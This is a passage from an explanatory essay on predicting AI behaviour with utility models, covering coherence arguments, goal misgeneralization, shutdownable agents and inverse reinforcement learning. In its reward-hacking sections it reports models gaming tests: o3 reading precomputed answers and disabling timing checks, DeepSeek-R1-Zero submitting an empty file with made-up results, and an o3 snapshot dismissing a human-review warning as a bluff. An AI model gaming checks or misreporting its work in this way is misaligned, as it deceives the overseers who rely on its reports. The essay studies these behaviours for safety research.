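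The last drawback Bales describes is especially a problem for Omohundro. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing its successor. If it removes the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying to make things worse. A system that can rewrite itself therefore doesn't always have a clear reason to make its preferences coherent.

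Bales settles on the weaker claim that the forces shaping AI systems will push them towards approximately maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations where someone could exploit them. Even this predicts nothing until we limit the possible utility functions, because Shah's construction can fit a utility function to any behaviour. Bales suggests we could base the limits on studies of current training methods, or on a presumption that simple utility functions are more likely. Bales also recommends using several models of AI side by side, including game theory and looser ideas about goals.

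This comparison of drawbacks and benefits is incomplete because a system can lose out without anyone exploiting it. For example, a delivery robot might prefer sorting mail to charging, delivering to sorting, and charging to delivering. It could keep driving between the three rooms where it does these tasks until its battery died.

### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the waste caused by incoherence gives both an agent and its makers a reason to reform the agent, and puts it at a disadvantage against coherent rivals. Grace calls this a force, which only has to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, not rule any out.

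Grace argues that a system can be in conflict with itself even though Shah's construction fits its behaviour. For example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily chatting, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they settle their argument.

Grace's other example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Perhaps the assistant made these trades because it likes talking to gym salespeople. But if it only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason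 to change.

A modeller can check which explanation is right by giving the assistant a choice between the $5 membership and the $6 evening membership. If it takes the cheaper one, the three purchases probably went against its preferences.

Grace also predicts that if a system sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to trade more than ten, it will probably settle on a fixed rate of about 12. It is much less likely to develop a preference for one exact sequence of trades, as in Shah's construction, or an unrelated desire. So a modeller who finds small inconsistencies can reasonably expect a later version of the system to have similar preferences with fewer conflicts.

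Nobody knows how strongly training pushes AI systems towards coherence. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made humans coherent, and people still make the Allais choices. This is weak evidence about AI, since engineers can change a computer far faster than evolution changes a species. Training may also produce simple patches instead of coherence. As one commenter pointed out, a creature that keeps falling for the same money pump might learn only to avoid that pump. Thornley's rule of never taking something worse than an option already turned down is such a patch, though a very general one.

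Shah replied that Grace had assumed a system that already cares about fairly simple things. He agreed that coherence arguments apply to such a system, but disputed the idea that a system must care about things because it is intelligent, and doubted that this was true even of the language model GPT-3. They largely agreed in the end. The force Grace described can turn a system's weak goals into strong ones, but it may do nothing to a system with no goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from Grace's research group, includes the condition that the system must have some goals to begin with.

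Grace's claim depends on preferences inside the system rather than on its behaviour, and Ngo raised the more fundamental objection that nobody can yet say what those preferences are. Ngo compared utility to the health points of computer game characters, who die when their points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die after enough damage, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that such a number would still greatly help doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, and compared this to the use of utility in economics.

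Predicting an AI's choices is more like deciding whom to treat than like designing a liver, so Ngo's objection only somewhat weakens the model as a forecasting tool. It weakens Grace's claim more, because we can't say how strongly a system's preferences conflict without some way to identify those preferences. Comparisons like the one between the two gym memberships are a first step towards identifying them.

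*Contra "Strong Coherence"* raises a different doubt, based on evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but it produced mammals that value play, friendship and love for their own sake. This is good evidence that a single criterion can produce many separate values, but it isn't evidence against expected utility, because one utility function can give weight to all of them.

### What the training score rewards

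Some years after Shah published his argument, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it missed the point. He argued that if an AI is scored on later outcomes during training, strategies that go in circles will do worse. The same is true of living things, which is why most animals behave as if they had ranked desires rather than preferences that form loops. In his view, training will remove the loops even if they would maximize some strange utility function over histories.

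The researcher Steven Byrnes answered that this argument has two parts, first that the system cares about outcomes, and second that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will behave in certain dangerous ways. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough, since a system might want, for example, to ignore all planning and act at random. Byrnes agreed that developers train AI systems on outcomes, and that this is a good argument for the first part. But that developers train systems this way is a claim about what they do, so it needs its own evidence.

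Whether training removes a wasteful habit depends on what it rewards. Suppose training gives a robot 10 points for each delivery and takes away 1 point for each corridor it uses. If the robot drives round a loop of three corridors before every delivery, it loses 3 points each time, and training will tend to remove the habit. Now suppose that training instead rewards the robot for copying a human driver who always goes round the loop. The robot then gets full marks for going round too. Yudkowsky is right about the first robot, but we can't tell which robot we have without knowing what the training rewarded.

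The same discussion included the example of a play stock market run by teenagers who don't care about making the most pretend money but would love to see a share price hit 69 or 666. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Someone replied that those teenagers would soon run out of money, and the players who traded sensibly would then set the prices. This reply holds only if some players want money, or if someone removes the players who lose it. Developers decide which AI systems to remove, so the argument again depends on what developers select for.

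Training also penalizes some violations more than others. If the training score in the Allais lotteries is the amount of money won, a system that chooses the guaranteed $2,400 gives up an average of $9, because the riskier lottery pays $2,409 on average. But its payouts vary so much that it would take about 3,000 draws to distinguish this difference clearly from luck. The robot's loop, by contrast, reduces its score by 3 points out of 10 on every delivery. If training works on both, we should expect it to remove loops long before Allais-type reversals.

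Training can't penalize a violation of either kind if it never comes up. A delivery robot that would go in circles only during a fire alarm could keep that flaw through millions of ordinary deliveries. A modeller should therefore trust the expected-utility model most in situations like those where the system was graded on results. Even there, the training score doesn't show which goal the system has learned.

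### Do capable systems make consistent mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related question. When AI systems fail, do they fail in the same way each time, as a system that pursued the wrong goal might, or do they fail in a different way each time? The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

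error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error

In the coding tasks, each attempt gets 1 for every software test it passes and 0 for every test it fails, and a perfect attempt passes them all. If a model passes a certain test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Here are four invented models that each face ten tests:

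| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes each test 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Passes each test 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The last two models make the same number of mistakes, but we can predict the mistakes of only one of them. The first three rows show that when a model has the same chance of passing every test, its error-incoherence equals that chance, so a model can become more "incoherent" just by getting better.

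Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about a model's attitude to risky behaviour. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions.

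Harder questions tend to take longer, so difficulty could explain that result. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. For the software tasks, they separated attempts by the number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. This is the paper's most convincing result, because the comparison holds the question fixed and both groups scored about equally well.

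Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Performance also improved fastest with size on the hardest questions, so part of the trend could come from larger models sometimes being right where smaller ones were always wrong.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If this holds more widely, a modeller may be able to identify a system's goal but not predict whether it will succeed at a long task.

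Some kinds of variance are easy to reduce. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question left the bias unchanged but reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so with 32 answers about a thirty-second of it remained. A larger reasoning budget also made most models slightly more consistent, though not Sonnet 4. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

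From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that this goes well beyond the evidence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the researchers define "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense, then draw conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. One of the researchers conceded that the word had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Their paper now uses "error-incoherence".

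*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments can't support the conclusion, because a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the models would produce the same results. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question partly addresses this objection, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model that is unsure of an answer might both reason for longer and change its answer more often. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

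The narrow meaning matters for expected-utility modelling. Inconsistent errors don't show that an agent lacks a stable goal, since a weak chess player who always tries to win can lose in many different ways. An agent can also make consistent errors while having the right goal, as the pizza drone with the mislabelled map would if it left every pizza on the same highway. Testing a system's preferences would require looking at its choices between outcomes as well as its mistakes.

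The experiments also leave out the case that worries people most, in which the training objective differs from what its designers intended. Nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for them were not seriously wrong. They acknowledge that when an objective is wrong, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources would shrink. More capable systems would then fail more consistently, and in the direction the objective rewards.

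The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But a commenter noted that the survey's questions mix up having one simple goal with not working against oneself. A large company can have dozens of goals and still pursue most of them well. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies now deliberately train models for long tasks, which a model can't complete unless it keeps working toward the same end.

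Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, so the exact numbers may not describe current systems. A modeller can still use the study's method of running the same task at least 30 times and separating the failures that recur from those that don't. Recurring failures might reveal a wrong belief or an unintended goal. For the others, a rule with some randomness, such as softmax, will predict better than one that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

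### Training agents to have preferential gaps

Designers can also deliberately train for preferences that no utility function over outcomes fits. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They wanted agents that pursue a goal well but have no preference about how long they run, so that they would have no reason to resist being shut down.

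Thornley and colleagues trained agents that moved around small grids and collected coins of different values. Each grid also had a button that delayed shutdown, so an agent could choose between a short run and a long one. An agent trained in the usual way to collect as much as possible learns to choose whichever length offers more. Thornley and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. They divided the value of the coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. They also put the agent through a series of runs on the same grid and reduced the reward each time it chose a length it had already chosen in that series.

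A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose the agent always collects every coin it can, so each run is worth 1 point before the reduction. Each earlier run of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over four runs, an agent that always presses the button earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44 points. An agent that chooses at random in each run earns about 3.71 on average. Alternating would earn more, but the agent can't tell which run in the series it is on, so the best it can do is choose at random.

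The trained agents learned to choose between the two lengths more or less at random, and to collect coins effectively whichever they chose.

We can check that this is a gap in the agent's preferences rather than indifference by adding a coin. Within a long run, an agent trained like this prefers more coins to fewer. But if we add a coin that it can reach only in a long run, its reward is still highest when it chooses each length half the time, as with the egg and the album, because the most it could collect in a long run has risen too.

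A determined modeller can still find a utility function that fits such an agent. One would rank runs by the share of available coins collected, but then a coin's value would depend on which other coins were available. Another would rank whole series of runs by their total reward. Neither is defined over the outcomes we would naturally list, which are run length and coins collected.

The experiment partly meets the commenter's request for an example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. These agents were useful within their grids but far from powerful. Because their designers built the reward specially, the results don't show how often ordinary training leaves gaps in preferences. They do show that training can reward an agent for having gaps without making it bad at its task. A modeller who knew that a system had been trained this way should predict its choices between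 options of the same length, but not which length it will choose.

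## Using the training objective as the utility function

Developers rarely know what a trained system favours, but they know its training objective exactly, because they wrote the program that calculates it. A modeller could use that objective as the utility function and predict that the system will do whatever scores highest. This approach correctly predicts that coding agents will sometimes cheat on badly designed tests. But it wrongly predicts that a well-known game-playing agent would go after the coin that had earned it points in training, when the agent actually ran past it.

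### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it does more of what scored well. Suppose a system has two strategies for coding tasks, A and B, and uses A with probability p. In a simple version of a common approach called policy gradients, a single number controls the choice: the log-odds of A, or log(p / (1 − p)). Each attempt changes that number by an average of:

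learning rate × p(1 − p) × (reward for A − reward for B)

Suppose A is cheating, which earns 10, and B is an honest attempt, which earns 5. If the system cheats half the time, the average push towards cheating is 1.25 times the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If it cheats once in a thousand attempts, the push is about 250 times weaker, and if it never cheats, there is no push. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise argues that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it starts out exploring.

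If A and B earn the same reward, training does not, on average, push the system towards either, however often it uses each. So when two goals lead to equally good scores throughout training, the reward does not make the system more likely to end up with one than the other.

The reward appears only in the update, so the policy itself needn't contain any estimate of it.

The same objective can also affect models differently. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and found it harder than expected to train models to cheat using reinforcement learning. They suspect that their Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. When they instead fine-tuned models on examples, the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily.

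### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, and the agent learned to do this reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

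At least three goals fit the training record:

| Possible goal | Coin at the right end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Keeps going |

Moving the coin ruled out the first goal, and the passable wall distinguished between the other two. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" predicts its behaviour best.

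Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent in a new setting still acts capably but pursues something other than its training reward. An agent that got stuck or fell into a pit would also score badly, but attributing a goal to it wouldn't help us predict much about its behaviour. They suggest that training tends to produce a substitute goal when that goal is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

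The score alone can make this failure look like a partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, but a program that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, just by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also watched the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

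The paper's method lets the agent explore the new levels without reward and work out two candidate goals that fit its training. A person then picks the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human help, got it 65.42% of the time.

A little variety in training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variety is enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large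 region.

Their other experiments show how hard it is to predict the substitute goal. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward gave it no reason to favour colour over shape. Another agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned points for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

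Different parts of one agent may learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The reward estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, but the part that chose moves kept going through the wall whenever it could. A modeller who inferred the agent's goal from its reward estimates would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

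### Systems that exploit flawed scoring

The training objective is much better at predicting reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly designed score. As in the earlier coding example, a score often depends only on whether code passes some tests. If a system can pass them without solving the problem, the literal objective predicts that it will, whereas the designers' intention would lead us to expect a real solution.

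METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear examples of reward hacking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled the mechanism needed to time it properly. After o3 had planned this, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

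METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with real research. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs, but an instruction that gave more detail about the situation cut this to three in ten.

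*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models from 2025 or earlier on tasks with realistic shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited one, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of runs. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up results. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but afterwards learned mainly from examples rather than reinforcement learning, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. This difference is what we would expect if reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit scores, but Thaman notes that the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

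Longer tasks seem to leave more room for this. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents do on tests they can see and on hidden tests that combine the same features. All the leading agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Ordinary bad programming explains some of the gap, but clearly not all of it. For example, one 2,900-line "compiler" had memorized the test inputs.

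These rates are too low for systems that always maximize their score. Perhaps the models often didn't notice the shortcuts, or had learned in later training not to use them. The objective predicts the kind of cheating well, but not how often it happens.

Some attempts at cheating also couldn't have raised the score. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models hard coding problems in an environment that couldn't leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, for example by looking through the project's history for the official fix. METR likewise saw o3 write code to read the answers to programming contests when no one had supplied any. Gui argues that models learn to search for answers in training environments that do leak them. But a score-maximizer that mistakenly expected to find the answers would also search. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could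 let a model search and find nothing, then give it similar problems in the same environment. If it kept searching just as hard, habit would be the better explanation.

### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who led the earlier work on power-seeking, argues that people misunderstand what reward does. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task and get no reward. Turner doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents in general.

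Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot later learns that the button causes these changes. Turner questions why it would then want to press the button itself, since its training has strengthened ways of dealing with rubbish, not thoughts about buttons. If it cares about tidy rooms, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of clearing rubbish.

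Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward by arguing that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the green door did for the mail robot in the earlier example. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will end up maximizing reward, but they assume that it tries everything. Turner points out that people don't travel across the world to take cocaine just because it would be extremely rewarding.

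Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour systems that pursue reward. He added that a system would settle on completing the task only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Steven Byrnes disagreed, arguing that an agent might come to want task completion early on, while completing the task still earns reward. By the time it could distinguish the two, it might deliberately avoid situations that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden answered that this is less plausible if small differences between task completion and reward occur constantly. When people rate an AI's answers, for instance, it can almost always do slightly better by working out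 what will get the highest rating.

In the update formula, Turner's argument requires p to be close to zero, meaning that the agent almost never acts on thoughts about reward. Christiano and Finnveden's argument requires p to be above zero and acting on such thoughts to earn at least slightly more reward than the alternative. Turner's assumption is reasonable for a robot that starts training with no prior knowledge, but much less so for a language model, which has been trained on text about rewards, graders and exam technique before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged not having analysed that case, and later limited the essay's claim to certain training methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputes even the narrower claim, and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward.

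Others objected to Turner's account of the debate. Richard Ngo thought that fewer researchers were making the mistake than Turner supposed, and a researcher who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on the subject, said the main idea was already in it. Turner is right that a training method doesn't by definition make an agent want reward. We have to measure whether a particular system acts on its beliefs about reward.

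### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to do that in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about the grader, the program that scores the model's work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

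| Snapshot of o3 during training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both copies read about the same subjects, so the difference between them comes from their beliefs about what the grader rewarded. That difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. Before it read any of the documents, the late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate, so it was behaving as though graders reward finishing the task.

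These snapshots had no safety training, so they aren't a guide to the o3 that people used. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares the snapshots and the released version more directly. It instructs the model to output one kind of number but includes a stray line of data suggesting that a different kind earns a reward. The late snapshot followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released version. It sometimes did so even when the prompt included a warning that a person would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff. It ignored the hint when the line of data referred to a "cost" or "loss" instead of a reward, so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out.

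This is good evidence that o3 came to care about what its grader rewarded, in a sense that helps predict its choices. It doesn't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Predicting motivations from the training process

Levine writes that a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from the way developers trained it would be an important advance in AI safety. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a first sketch. For each motivation a system might have, they ask:

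1. What would a system with this motivation do in training?
2. How far would those actions cause the motivation to survive training and influence the system once people are using it?
3. How likely was the motivation to arise in the first place, for example because the model had picked it up from human writing or because it is simple?

They compare this to Bayes's rule, with the third answer as the prior and the second as the evidence.

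Here is an invented example. A coding agent earns a point for each test it passes, and 4 tests in every 100 contain mistakes, so they reject correct code. If each agent is good at getting what it wants, the results might be:

| Motivation | Points per 100 tests | What it does when no one is testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | 96 | Writes correct code |
| Get a high reward | 100 | Looks for anything that might be grading it |
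| Gain power in the long term | 100 | Seeks power when it can |
| A mixture of narrow habits, such as passing visible tests | 100 | Depends on the habits |

Training favours the last three motivations over the one the developers want, but it favours those three equally, so which of them a model learns depends on the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris find that arguments about the prior point in different directions. Many possible long-term goals would lead a system to seek power, for instance, but narrow habits take less reasoning and may therefore be easier to learn. The desire to write correct code could also survive if the model starts out with it and never happens to try cheating.

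They also describe an experiment that could distinguish some of the motivations, in which developers credibly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system that wants reward would accept, while one that wants long-term influence would refuse, because accepting would give developers a reason to retrain it. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that o3's snapshots had in effect failed a test like this, so they were probably after immediate reward. The reply was that a power-seeking model might also have followed the hint, since it could correctly expect that developers wouldn't seriously retrain it over something so minor.

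The behavioral selection model leaves out a good deal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by its main author, concedes that a system's reflection on its own goals might turn out to be the strongest influence on them, and predicts that AI systems will pick up motivations from one another during use. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked how the model applies to systems that keep learning after release, for which selection never stops. The model also doesn't quantify its priors, so for now it is better at listing possible motivations than at choosing between them. Its most useful prediction is that a flawed score pushes a system away from what its developers intended.

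### When the objective is a reasonable stand-in

Before using a training objective to predict a system's behaviour, a modeller should:

1. **Use the score as the program calculated it.** Include its mistakes, time limits and penalties. If a test rejected correct code in training, the utility function should too.
2. **Look for a score in the new situation.** The objective is most useful when the system faces something like its training tasks, with tests to pass or a judge to satisfy. "Pass the tests" says little about how a coding agent will answer a customer's email.
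3. **List other goals that would have scored as well.** If they all recommend the same action now, there is no need to choose between them. If they don't, test the system somewhere they disagree, as the passable wall did in CoinRun. A later section covers how far wrong the prediction can be when the learned goal is only correlated with the objective.
4. **Check whether the system ever tried the strategy.** Records of its attempts during training can show whether it found an exploit and earned a reward for it.
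5. **Find out what the system believes about its grader.** It may search for answers that aren't there or ignore a flaw that it hasn't noticed.
6. **Account for every stage of training.** The late snapshot of o3 is a poor guide to the released version, because safety training came in between.
7. **Compare the prediction with a simple rule.** An agent that gets 59% of the coins looks as if it wants them until we learn that running to the right gets 55.5%.

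## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

A modeller who doesn't trust the training objective can infer what the system favours from what it does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a policy and looks for a reward that the policy would maximize, which reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem of finding a policy that earns a given reward. The inferred reward is the agent's own, so it serves as the utility function.

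In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave two methods for inferring an agent's reward function when its whole policy is known, and a third for when only samples of its behaviour are available. The main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, they preferred reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also penalized large rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in all but a few states.

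Ng and Russell wanted to infer the reward because they considered it a "transferable definition of the task". We can use a robot's policy to predict where it turns in one building, but if we know its reward, we might also be able to predict what it will do in another.

### Three rooms and two rewards

Suppose a robot starts in a depot, where it can wait or enter a corridor. From the corridor it can go on to the mail room, which ends the run, or return to the depot. Its discount factor γ is 0.9, and we always see it go straight to the mail room. Both of these rewards explain that:

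| Move | Mail reward | Corridor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to corridor | 0 | −9 |
| Corridor to mail room | 10 | 20 |
| Corridor to depot | 0 | 10 |

The mail reward gives the robot points for delivering mail. The corridor reward does too, but it also penalizes the robot for entering the corridor and gives it 10 points for leaving in any direction.

The two are related by potential-based shaping. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with 0 for a state that ends the run, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

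new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is −10 for the corridor and 0 for the other rooms. Entering the corridor earns 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, and going on to the mail room earns 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. Over a whole run, the changes cancel out. Going straight to the mail room is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the mail reward and −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9 with the corridor reward. Turning back once before delivering is worth 7.29 with either reward. So we can't tell the two rewards apart by watching the robot in this building, even if it sometimes makes mistakes and we watch it forever.

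Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step does too if all runs last equally long, but here their lengths differ. With an extra 2 points per step, waiting in the depot forever would be worth 20, and going straight to the mail room only 12.8.

Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the best move beats the alternative by a wide margin, but the margin is the same for both rewards in the table. Their penalty on the size of rewards favours the mail reward. That is a sensible guess about a delivery robot, but we would make the same guess if the robot actually disliked corridors.

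An observer can keep every reward that fits the behaviour instead of guessing which one is right. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that recent research has moved towards this approach. A modeller can then make predictions from each reward and trust those on which all the rewards agree. The two rewards here give different predictions if the robot becomes less patient. If γ falls to 0.4, going to the mail room is worth 4 with the mail reward but −1 with the corridor reward, so a robot with the corridor reward would stay in the depot.

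### Which ambiguities affect predictions

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged, and which of those changes matter for a given use. An ambiguity is harmless for that use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

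If we only want to predict an agent in the environment where we observed it, ambiguity about its reward function is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent follows the softmax rule, any reward function that fits its behaviour perfectly ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If an agent never makes mistakes, we usually learn only which actions it considers best, not how much worse it considers the others. A softmax agent's occasional mistakes help us infer the difference because it makes worse mistakes less often.

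Two utility functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. The delivery robot at the staircase had a utility of 3 if it slipped on the short route and 100 if it didn't. With a 20% risk of slipping, the short route was worth 80.6. Suppose a second robot has a utility of 83 for slipping on that route and 80 for arriving safely, so it slightly prefers slipping. Its short route is also worth 0.2 × 83 + 0.8 × 80 = 80.6, so it behaves exactly like the original robot as long as the risk stays at 20%. If the risk rises to 60%, the short route is worth 41.8 to the original robot and 81.8 to the second. The long route is worth 79.2 to both, so only the second robot still takes the short one.

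Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the new environment responds differently to even one action in one state, some rewards that fit the old data perfectly are as far apart as possible in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided the agent's actions affect what happens. A modeller therefore can't get a guarantee from one environment. These are worst cases, though, and a method biased towards simple rewards might never pick such a strange one. The result for changed environments also requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, as it does on the stairs.

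Watching the agent in several environments can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the robot follows the softmax rule with a known temperature of 10, and we know that the long route is worth 79.2. It takes the short route 53% of the time when the risk is 20% and 2% of the time when the risk is 60%. From exact versions of those rates we can work out that the short route is worth 80.6 in one case and 41.8 in the other. If x is the utility of slipping and y the utility of arriving safely, then:

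0.2x + 0.8y = 80.6

0.6x + 0.4y = 41.8

The only solution is x = 3 and y = 100, so we can rule out the possibility that the robot likes falling. If the short route had three possible results instead of two, we would need a third level of risk.

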